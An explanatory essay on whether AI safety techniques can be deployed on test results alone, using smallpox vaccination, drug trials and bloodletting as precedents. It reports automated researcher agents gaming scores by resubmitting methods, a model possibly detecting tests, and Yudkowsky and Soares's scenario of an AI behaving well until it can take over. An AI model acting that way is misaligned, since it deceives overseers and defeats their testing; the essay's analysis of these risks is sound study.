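# Smallpox vaccination before germ theory: does an effective safety intervention need a known mechanism before it is deployed?

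## Smallpox protection before germ theory, and the comparison with AI

Smallpox vaccination protects a person against smallpox by infecting them with cowpox or a closely related virus. The English country doctor Edward Jenner published the method in 1798. An older procedure, variolation, used matter from smallpox sores, and doctors in England and Boston took it up in 1721. Both procedures protected people long before anyone could correctly explain why. Scientists did not generally accept germ theory, the idea that specific microbes cause specific infectious diseases, until the later nineteenth century, and they did not distinguish viruses from bacteria until the 1890s.

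Companies that build AI systems rely on safety techniques, which are changes to a system's training, instructions or supervision that aim to reduce harmful behaviour. They can measure how much a technique reduces that behaviour, but they mostly cannot explain how it works. People disagree about whether developers may deploy such a technique before anyone understands it, and smallpox vaccination is a natural precedent for that debate.

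### Smallpox and the two procedures

Smallpox began with high fever, fatigue and severe back pain. Two or three days later, a rash appeared on the face and hands and spread over the rest of the body. Its bumps filled with clear liquid, then with pus, and finally crusted over and fell off. People caught the disease from droplets during close contact with a sick person, and sometimes from contaminated clothing or bedding. The case fatality (the share of people with a disease who die of it) was up to 30%, according to the World Health Organization's overview, *Smallpox*. Many survivors kept pockmarks for life and some went blind, but they gained long-term immunity, as Weiss and Esparza note in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* (2015). Both procedures use that immunity by causing a mild infection to prevent a dangerous one later.

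Variolation, which eighteenth-century doctors called inoculation, means deliberately infecting a person with matter from a smallpox sore. The historian Anita Guerrini, in *Smallpox in the archives*, describes the Turkish version that reached western Europe. The inoculator chose a healthy young person with a mild case, pricked one or more of the pustules with a needle, and put the matter into several scratches on the recipient, usually on the arm and deep enough to draw blood. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the British ambassador in Constantinople, wrote home in 1717 about the old women who did this work every September, carrying the matter in a nutshell.

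European doctors at first made inoculation more elaborate. They cut a small incision in each arm, laid a thread soaked in smallpox matter in it, and bandaged the thread in place for about 48 hours (Eriksen, 2013, *Cure or Protection*). Fever came on after seven or eight days and pustules after about ten, normally fewer than in smallpox caught the ordinary way. In the 1760s the surgeon Daniel Sutton and others simplified the method to a shallow scratch with fresh pus and no bandage, which caused milder attacks. With either method, patients had real smallpox and could pass it on, and in the early years about one in fifty died.

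Vaccination used the same operation as variolation, but with matter from cowpox instead of smallpox. Cowpox produces sores on the teats of cows and on the hands of people who milk them. In his first trial, in 1796, Jenner made two shallow cuts about half an inch long in a boy's arm and inserted matter from a dairymaid's sore. The pathologist Arthur Boylston, in *Smallpox inoculation*, calls the two methods identical apart from the infectious material on the lancet. This similarity helped vaccination spread, because families who already trusted variolation saw only a small change.

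Cowpox was hard to obtain at first because it appeared in Jenner's district only every few years. Vaccinators therefore took fluid, which they called lymph, from the sore of one vaccinated person and used it to vaccinate the next. Jenner tested this arm-to-arm method on a chain of children. In a 2010 commentary for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments, Alfredo Morabia traces the chain through four successive transfers. From the 1860s, producers increasingly grew the vaccine on calves instead.

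The idea of using cowpox came out of variolation. According to Boylston's *The origins of vaccination* (2012), also written for the James Lind Library, in 1768 a Gloucestershire surgeon, John Fewster, was variolating people in large groups and found that some did not react however often he tried. One of these, a farmer, mentioned that he had recently had a bad case of cowpox. Fewster asked the others who had not reacted, and they had had it too. Boylston says Jenner's first biographer invented the better-known version, in which a milkmaid gives Jenner the idea.

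### From the first written accounts to eradication

Nobody knows where variolation began. Boylston's companion article for the James Lind Library, *The origins of inoculation* (2012), traces the earliest written discussion to a Chinese book of 1549 and finds no good support for the common claim that Indian texts described the practice thousands of years ago. Chinese practitioners blew smallpox matter up the patient's nose. In Bengal, travelling Brahmins pricked it into the skin with an iron needle. By 1700, people in North Africa and much of the Ottoman Empire were using methods similar to the Bengali one.

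In 1714 the Royal Society in London published a physician's report of variolation in Constantinople. Montagu, by then back in England, asked the surgeon Charles Maitland to variolate her daughter during the epidemic of 1721. In Boston the same year, the minister Cotton Mather persuaded a local doctor, Zabdiel Boylston, to try it. Mather had first heard of variolation from Onesimus, an African man he held in slavery, who had a scar on his arm from the procedure.

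Jenner's *Inquiry*, a short book making the case for cowpox, followed in 1798. Parliament outlawed variolation in 1840 and made vaccination compulsory in 1853, while the cause of smallpox was still unknown. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch then linked particular microbes to particular diseases in the second half of the century. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* recounts that the vaccine's active ingredient was identified as a virus only in 1905, when the Italian pathologist Adelchi Negri proved that it passed through filters fine enough to stop bacteria. WHO stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

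### What doctors believed in the meantime

Doctors in 1721 knew that smallpox was contagious and that survivors rarely caught it again. They explained the disease through humoral medicine, which treats health as a balance of bodily fluids. Many believed that people were born with a seed of smallpox in their blood, that impurities in the air (miasmas) activated it, and that the illness purged it from the body. They therefore saw variolation as a way to bring on this purge under controlled conditions.

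Because of this theory, physicians prepared patients with laxatives, emetics and special diets, fitted to each person's constitution. The Danish crown prince's treatment took 84 days in all. When the simpler method arrived in the 1760s, some physicians worried that such a mild illness would not cleanse the body enough.

The doctors had many explanations, but they were wrong. A few doctors noticed that the practice did not depend on the theory. In *Upon the Folly and Danger of Hypotheses*, an 1814 article, the London surgeon James Woodham disagreed with a colleague who still believed that people are born with a "principle" of smallpox, which the disease expels. Woodham accepted as established fact that people who have had smallpox, naturally or by inoculation, do not generally get it again. He thought the expulsion theory could not be proved at all, and he saw no need to replace it.

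### Three things that "knowing the mechanism" can mean

A mechanism is the parts and steps by which an intervention produces its effect. The question of whether doctors knew the mechanism of vaccination could mean three different things, and the answer depends on which is meant.

Jenner could not know that the protective component of his lymph was a virus, and the identity of that virus is still unsettled. Esparza, Nitsche and Damaso (2018) conclude in *Beyond the myths* that the only certainty is that he used some orthopoxvirus, a member of the genus that includes the smallpox, cowpox and horsepox viruses. The vaccine used in the eradication campaign contained another member of the genus, vaccinia virus. According to *Gene duplication, gene loss, and recombination events with variola virus*, it is still uncertain when vaccinators began to use it.

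Another question is how the intervention works, step by step. Infection with one orthopoxvirus leaves a person immune to others, partly because of antibodies, the blood proteins that recognise an infectious agent. *Innate immunity and adjuvants* dates the discovery of antibodies to the end of the nineteenth century, when Shibasaburo Kitasato and Emil von Behring protected animals against tetanus with serum from other animals.

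The remaining question is when the intervention will stop working. Within a decade of the *Inquiry*, vaccinated people were catching smallpox. Later, a patient whom Jenner himself had vaccinated ten years earlier had a severe case. It eventually became clear that the protection wore off, and that in some people it was complete for only three to five years.

Doctors learned from watching their patients that vaccination's protection fades, generations before anyone had found a virus or an antibody. But they learned this only after telling parents that the protection was permanent. People deciding whether to rely on an intervention most need to know its limits, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether developers can find the limits of safety measures in time by observation alone.

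### How developers train and test a language model

Current chatbots and AI agents run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it. Each model contains a neural network, which turns input into output through a very long series of simple calculations. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them.

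Training starts with pretraining. The network receives a passage from an enormous collection of text and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else. It has also learned the ugly and dangerous material in the text, and it does not yet behave like an assistant.

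Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Several common safety techniques are versions of these steps. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of good answers to risky requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the scores. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and then train the model to respond properly to those prompts.

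Developers mostly judge whether a technique worked by scoring the model's responses to inputs it did not see in training. Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes before safety training, and with 10 of them afterwards. If nothing else about the model or the test has changed, the training caused the drop. This is outcome evidence, which shows that results differ with and without the intervention, but not why. The developer can collect it without examining the model's weights.

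Mechanistic evidence, which concerns the parts and steps in between, is much harder to get. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they don't choose the individual weights or write the rule by which the finished model declines a request.

The drop from 200 to 10 could therefore have more than one cause. The model might have learned to recognise harmful purposes in general. It might have learned only the phrasings common in such tests, in which case it would still comply with a harmful request in unusual words. Or it might have learned to detect when someone is testing it. Each of these would produce the same score. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with the same inputs and outputs can run very different computations,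 and that behavioural tests cannot distinguish them.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to tell them apart by studying the model's internal computations. Developers are better placed than Jenner, who had no means of seeing a virus, because they can read every weight, change any of them and watch what happens. But so far researchers have only partly managed to turn these billions of numbers into an account of what the model is doing.

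### The question, and an early use of the precedent

Several years before chatbots came into general use, the lawyer Matt Scherer, in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (2017), discussed the worry that even the builders of deep neural networks could not fully explain what their systems did. His subject is closely related to the question of whether a developer may deploy a safety technique because tests show that it works, before anyone can explain it. Scherer called the worry a real concern but saw no reason to ban opaque AI outright. He argued that medicine had often produced safe and effective treatments that nobody understood, and gave Jenner's vaccine as his first example. He did want such systems to be rigorously tested before they reached the public.

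Scherer oversimplifies the history by saying that eighteenth-century doctors blamed disease on bad-smelling fumes and leaving out the humours. This does little harm to his argument, which depends only on the doctors being wrong. A larger problem is that he compares the vaccine with a whole AI system, which brings its own dangers. A safety technique is a closer counterpart because, like vaccination, people use it to reduce a danger that comes from something else. The match is still imperfect, because smallpox was killing people whether or not Jenner vaccinated anyone, while the developer who tests a safety technique usually also decides whether to release the model that makes it necessary.

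## The view that tested results are enough

Some people think a developer may deploy a safety technique once careful tests show that it reduces harm. They value an explanation of how it works but don't think deployment has to wait for one. They argue that people want an intervention for what it does, so its results should decide whether to use it, and a fair comparison can reveal those results without any theory. If the intervention works, waiting for a theory means that people die who could have been saved. They also point out that theories that sounded right have led doctors to harm their patients, so an explanation is less of a safeguard than it appears.

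### Judging an intervention by its effects

Scherer, who cited Jenner's vaccine in defence of opaque AI, based his main argument on modern drugs. Doctors prescribe tricyclic antidepressants for both depression and nerve pain, though pharmacologists have only hypotheses about why the drugs help. Scherer thinks society can accept this because companies have to test a drug at length before selling it, and the tests would very likely reveal any hidden danger. He wanted similar testing for AI, at least where a system's own designers cannot follow its decisions. He doubted that a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could work for AI, and expected courts to push companies into more testing. He acknowledged that this would strengthen large companies' hold on the market, because they can afford long tests more easily than small companies can.

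This argument relies on testing instead of understanding, so its strength depends on the quality of the tests. Scherer could cite decades of drug trials, but he gave no evidence that tests of AI systems find hidden dangers equally well.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak came to a similar conclusion about AI in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which argues that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". He uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to comply, reliably and reasonably, with a specification of how it should behave. A common argument holds that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system they do not understand. Barak replied that people already use specifications, regulations and contracts to control corporations and large computer programs they do not completely understand.

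Barak also suspects that the computations inside a model are messy. If so, no account of them could be both simple enough for a person to follow and correct in 99.999% of cases. For safety, he would choose reliability over readability. He would still use interpretability as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods produces more deception, and he allows that it may turn out to be necessary.

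The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks. A regulator who has never seen the inside of a firm still knows a good deal about how people behave, and engineers can read the source code of a large program, but nobody has comparable background knowledge of a neural network. Barak's discussion of aviation also shows how much his approach requires. Commercial airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but they took 50 years to cut the death rate by a factor of roughly 100. Airlines could also track a single result, whether the plane landed safely. Barak points out that a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, and that its developers do not have 50 years.

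### Comparison without theory

The philosopher Jeremy Howick has defended outcome evidence in the most detail. He writes about evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s and ranks comparisons between groups of patients above both expert opinion and reasoning about how the body works. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), he argues against the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that scientists need evidence of a mechanism as well as a difference in results to establish a cause.

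A comparative study collects outcome evidence by giving a treatment to some people and not to others. It is difficult to make the two groups alike in every other way that matters. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, which, with enough patients, tends to balance the groups even on factors no one has thought of. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, quotes the ethicist Richard Ashcroft, who finds the method attractive because researchers can use it while knowing "little or nothing" about the disease or the drug, and even though their more basic theories "could simply be wrong".

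Hormone replacement therapy shows why the balance matters. In 1987 researchers compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and the women on oestrogen seemed less likely to die from any cause except cancer. The benefit also had a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats and reduce clotting. But a large randomised trial in 2002 suggested that the therapy made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. According to Howick, women in the earlier studies who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. No hormone could plausibly explain that difference, so the groups must have led different lives from the start.

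Eighteenth-century doctors did not run randomised trials of variolation, and by the standard in Howick's *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), they did not necessarily need to. That standard requires the effect to be larger than all the other plausible differences between the groups could produce together. Doctors trust defibrillators to restart stopped hearts and tracheotomies to open blocked airways without a randomised trial of either. In the 1720s, the physician James Jurin's tables of deaths showed that variolation also had such a large effect.

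AI developers can make a cleaner comparison than doctors can, because they can test two copies of a model that differ only in the safety technique. If the scores differ, developers can be confident that the technique caused the difference, but much less sure that the score measures the harm they care about.

### What waiting costs

Aspirin relieved pain for about a century before anyone identified how it works. Doctors still do not fully understand general anaesthesia, and they are not certain how deep brain stimulation suppresses the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Howick lists all three as treatments that medicine rightly accepted on their results. He thinks life expectancy in many countries would have risen decades earlier if governments had acted on the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer before scientists worked out the mechanism.

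His most famous case is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity clinic. In 1847 Semmelweis had the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer mothers died of puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth. Many leading doctors still rejected his conclusion. Russo and Williamson cite the episode as a sign that medicine requires a mechanism before it accepts a cause. Howick argues that this requirement was a mistake, and that many mothers and babies would have lived if hospitals had acted on Semmelweis's results.

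It is less clear that the lack of an explanation held hospitals back. Howick himself says only that doctors "arguably" rejected the findings for lack of germ theory. Semmelweis did offer an explanation, that doctors were carrying decaying matter from corpses to the women they examined, but it conflicted with what most of his colleagues believed about the disease. It also implied that they had been killing their own patients, and he did not publish a full account until 1861. At the time of his findings, doctors had already been vaccinating against smallpox for almost fifty years without a correct explanation. Lack of a theory alone therefore cannot have made doctors refuse a treatment, although it probably made refusing easier. The case is better evidence of the harm caused by the delay than of the reasons for it.

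### The "alchemy" dispute

Machine learning researchers had a similar argument in December 2017. At NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Ali Rahimi accepted a prize for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht, and said in his speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

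Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called this insulting and wrong. In his reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Attacking engineers for building things before a theory explains them, he wrote, "is like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz." He thought theory comes later because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful.

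LeCun also thought that demanding theory too early had set his field back. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because no one could prove that training them would settle on a good solution, even though the networks often worked well. They turned to methods that came with proofs. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. A few days after the speech, Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they mainly wanted better experiments and were less concerned with mathematical theory. They admired batch normalisation, a widely used trick for training neural networks, though they admitted that they did not understand it. They complained that "experiment" had come to mean trying things until the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, went up. They wanted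 researchers to run controlled experiments to find out what a complex system is doing, as experimental physicists do, and to say "because it worked" only as a last resort.

Rahimi and Recht asked for a stricter kind of testing, which someone who puts results first can readily accept. Nobody in this dispute wanted to ban methods that people could not explain. LeCun's examples are also easier cases than a safety technique, because everyone can see when a steam engine stops working. A model whose safety technique has failed may go on giving good answers until it meets a situation that the developers never tested. LeCun also names only devices that worked. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 Quanta Magazine column that largely takes his side, points out that alchemy promised far more than it delivered.

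### A convincing mechanism that killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills without an electric shock to the heart. Large studies had found that 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths were associated with irregular rhythms. Several drugs reliably suppressed the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that they would prevent deaths and prescribed them widely.

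The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987 at 27 clinical centres, tested that reasoning. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design. The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this first phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients went on to the main comparison, so a drug had already produced the effect on which the theory relied in everyone compared. The investigators then randomly assigned them to receive either the active drug or a placebo.

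After an average of ten months, patients on encainide or flecainide were dying at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, later reported a slightly higher final death count in both groups.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
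| Deaths from irregular rhythm and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) recounts that the trial went on with moricizine alone, which soon gave similarly bad results. When the investigators published their fuller analysis of the first two drugs, they still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but they did not need to know this to stop giving them. Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That estimate extrapolates from the trial to everyone who took the drugs, so it is much less certain than the trial's own numbers.

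Howick gives two general reasons why a convincing mechanism can mislead. The body is so complicated that researchers rarely identify every process a drug sets off, and even a process they do know may respond unpredictably. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Wilde adds that a good story about how a treatment works can lead people to stop checking whether it works.

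The philosopher Bennett Holman reads the case differently. On his account, as described in Leefmann (2021), *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, experts disagreed from the beginning about the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed the beats suppressed. Before the drugs reached the market, the FDA and the manufacturers held a conference on whether the approval trials should measure deaths or extra beats, which were cheaper to study. A cardiologist with industry funding led the panel and, according to Holman, used the position to prevent critical discussion. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure.

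If Holman is right, the drugs had passed their tests before anyone prescribed them, but the tests measured extra heartbeats instead of deaths. The theory is still partly to blame, because it made extra beats look like a fair substitute for deaths. But the case then also counts against relying on results that don't measure the outcome that matters. Most AI safety scores are similar substitutes. A developer counts bad answers to test prompts because nobody can wait to count the disasters a deployed model might cause.

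Howick accepts that a mechanism can sometimes justify a treatment. One example is radiotherapy for a goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland, that presses on the windpipe. Doctors already knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres safely, and they needed only simple mechanics to see that a smaller obstruction lets in more air. Howick thinks this was enough to recommend the treatment, and he questions whether the trial that later confirmed it was ethical. His examples of failed mechanisms are a selection, and nobody has counted how often mechanistic reasoning has led doctors to the right treatment.

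### Bloodletting and the problem of picking winners

Smallpox protection is also a selected example. We remember vaccination because it worked, but doctors before germ theory used many other treatments that they could not correctly explain. A critic can fairly object that someone who trusted all of those treatments might have been harmed.

European doctors bled patients with fevers and inflammation for centuries. In the early 1800s the Paris doctor François Broussais taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ, which he treated by covering the skin over it with leeches. According to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*, France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833. Doctors had a theory for bloodletting and could point to patients who had recovered after it. The same was true of variolation in 1721, so a doctor who looked only for a plausible theory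 and some recovered patients could not have told that variolation was the good treatment and bloodletting the bad one.

Defenders of the results-first view answer that doctors could have told them apart by counting results. Smallpox inoculation was among the first treatments studied this way. The James Lind Library's *The introduction of numerical methods to assess the effects of medical interventions* traces the practice of presenting medical results in tables to the inoculation figures of the 1720s. Bloodletting for pneumonia was not studied similarly until 1828, when the Paris physician Pierre Louis published an analysis of 77 previously healthy patients. He compared 41 patients first bled on days one to four of the illness with 36 first bled on days five to nine. The illness was about three days shorter in the early group, but 44% of them died, compared with 25% of the late group, a result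 Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

Louis's numbers were not strong enough to condemn bloodletting. Every patient in the study had been bled, so he could compare only early bleeding with late bleeding. The patients bled on the first day included more people over fifty, and those bled late had already survived the first days of the illness. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Louis concluded that bloodletting had narrow uses, and he went on recommending it for severe inflammation of important organs. In *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), he imagined a better test, which would take 500 patients in an epidemic without selection, give them one treatment, and compare them with another 500 who received a different one.

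Other hospitals then began to publish figures. *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) collected European results, mostly from 1820 to 1859, in which 19.9% of pneumonia patients died with bloodletting and 12.8% without it. The Vienna physician József Dietl lost 17 of the 85 patients he bled and 36 of the 295 he did not. The gap varied widely between cities. In Stockholm the death rates were 11.5% with bleeding and 10.2% without. In Edinburgh they were 34.3% and 2.6%, a difference too large for bleeding alone to explain. Most of the patients who were not bled were treated in later years, when other parts of their care had probably changed too.

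Counting patients' outcomes took decades to turn the evidence against bloodletting, although the statisticians A. B. Hill and I. D. Hill, whom Howick quotes at the front of his book, thought impartial comparison would have exposed its dangers "quickly". Brabin describes strong professional opposition to Louis, whose findings undermined the way his colleagues practised, and the Edinburgh infirmary went on bleeding pneumonia patients through the 1840s. The comparisons were also poor. Still, counting supported inoculation and not bloodletting, so it separated the two treatments better than theory had. The reply to the critic therefore only partly succeeds. The smallpox precedent supports using an unexplained treatment when someone has compared its results fairly, which rules out most treatments then in use.

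### Safety research driven by scores

The problem of picking winners recurs when researchers try many techniques and keep whichever scores best. AI agents can now do this on a large scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request).

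Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before training) ÷ (perfect score − score before training)

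A model that went from 60% to 90% would get 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the root of their product, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark got zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents had to describe each method and the motivation for it but did not have to establish why it worked.

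The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. To check that the methods did not suit only the benchmarks the agents had worked with, Chen and colleagues used another benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The best methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

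The study also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scores were noisy, so the highest of 150 is partly luck. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

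This is strong evidence that researchers can do useful safety work guided by scores alone, at least on failures they already know how to measure. Mechanistic research still contributed, because some of the methods against jailbreaks edited a direction in the model's internal activity that interpretability researchers had earlier linked to refusing requests. The idea for that edit could not have come from the scores, which were used to decide whether to keep it.

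Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also have no target when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry about automating that kind of research. They argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks whose results people find hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in such work that neither they nor their human overseers notice, and developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it was not.

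## The view that an explanation must come first when failure could be catastrophic

A developer who relies on test scores assumes that a model will keep behaving as it did in the tests. Some people think this assumption is reasonable for ordinary products but not when a single failure could be catastrophic. They argue that in such cases developers should not rely on a technique until someone can explain why it works.

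They start from the fact that a test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. To expect the same result in new conditions, a developer needs a reason to think that the differences don't matter, and a theory of how the technique works can supply one. Developers can usually manage without a theory by trying the technique in the new conditions and fixing whatever goes wrong, but they can't do this if nobody survives the first failure. Barez and colleagues, who are not committed to this view, agree that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and that such tests cannot support a guarantee about inputs unlike the ones tested.

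### Testing before, relying after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute develop this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when no AI is capable enough to kill its operators or resist correction. "After" begins once a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers need techniques that will work After, even though they have to do all their testing Before.

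They argue that more realistic tests do not solve the problem, because the AI's options differ between the two periods. They imagine someone who is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job. His good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

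Developers could instead trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. Developers could also try to read the AI's internal state and predict what it would do with real power. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work, and nobody could fully test the theory until an AI had the power. *AI safety seems hard to measure* similarly compares studying today's weaker systems to trying to learn human medicine by experimenting only on mice.

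One might answer that AI will become dangerous gradually, so developers will see small failures and learn from them before a large one. This would help a good deal if the small failures resembled the large one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time when an AI has a real option of taking over, and an AI waiting for that moment would have no reason to fail in small ways earlier. One of the two sides' main disagreements is whether AI systems would wait like this.

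The before-and-after argument shows only that good test results leave the outcome After uncertain, not that it will be bad. Soares expects the worst for a separate reason. He thinks training gives an AI goals that merely accompanied high scores, much as evolution favoured people who passed on their genes and produced people who like ice cream. Someone who rejects this account of training can still accept that the tests are inconclusive, and may then think the remaining risk worth taking.

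### A theory that failed outside its range

Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe that having a theory is enough. Their example is Newton's 1687 theory of motion and gravity, which predicted far more, and far more accurately, than anything before it, but goes wrong at speeds close to that of light. At a satellite's speed of about 8 kilometres a second, the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy is off by less than one part in a billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the real energy is more than three times what the formula gives. Engineers who tested the formula only at ordinary speeds would not have found the error.

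Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newtonian mechanics would have many successful predictions to support their theory, but they would still fail. One of the few warnings would be that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than the theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. A regulator would have to forbid the delivery because of that discrepancy, and they doubt that a real regulator could tell that the answer should be no.

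This example also counts against relying on explanations. Newton's theory had passed more tests than any current account of a neural network, and it would still have misled the people who trusted it. An explanation helps only if it holds in the new conditions, which no one can fully confirm in advance. Soares accepts this, writing that even after great scientific progress, people using a very powerful AI would be "trusting a novel and untested scientific theory".

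The example does show one advantage of having a theory, because astronomers noticed Mercury's small deviation only by comparing its position with the one Newton's theory predicted. But they could not tell from the deviation alone what caused it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the theory was right and an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Astronomers tried to explain Mercury's deviation the same way and searched for a planet that did not exist. Most successful theories have some unexplained results, so a regulator who treated every one as a reason to refuse approval would rarely approve anything.

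Newton's theory is also adequate for putting a satellite into orbit. Soares concludes that anyone who does use a very powerful AI should give it the most limited task that serves the purpose, so that it stays closer to conditions people understand.

### Soares on AI as a science

Soares had made a broader case in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), which begins "AI used to be a science." Early researchers tried to work out how minds think. They failed, and their successors found that they could build capable systems without this understanding, by training enormous networks on vast amounts of data. Soares thinks that interpretability researchers may be laying a foundation for a science of artificial minds, but that most of the field no longer aims for one. Rahimi had made a similar complaint when he called machine learning "alchemy", but Rahimi wanted better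 experiments, whereas Soares wants to restrict who may build more powerful AI.

Soares would prefer a world where a developer could apply for a licence to make a system more capable only if it had "a full detailed understanding of the system", could justify the need for the increase, and could show why the increase would not be catastrophic. He says researchers with such understanding could write by hand programs that do parts of what trained networks do and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could also predict a system's strange failures before anyone ran into them. Several teams with these skills would have competing theories of how larger systems will think, and officials could follow the scientific consensus about which theories were promising.

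He expects something much worse, in which one company points out how rarely its model says bad words, another reports that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AIs watch one another. He expects officials to have no theory for judging these claims, while the people who want to go ahead have money and status. The results-first view has the same problem, because a regulator who looks only at scores still has to decide which scores matter.

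Soares does not think rushing to understand AI would be safe either. He expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess. Researchers who untangled it well enough to control the system would also see how to make it work better, and he guesses that these improvements would come first. He therefore wants the world to stop building more powerful AI. "Make AI a science again" is his second choice, and he thinks it would work only if something prevented the new science from leading to catastrophe along the way.

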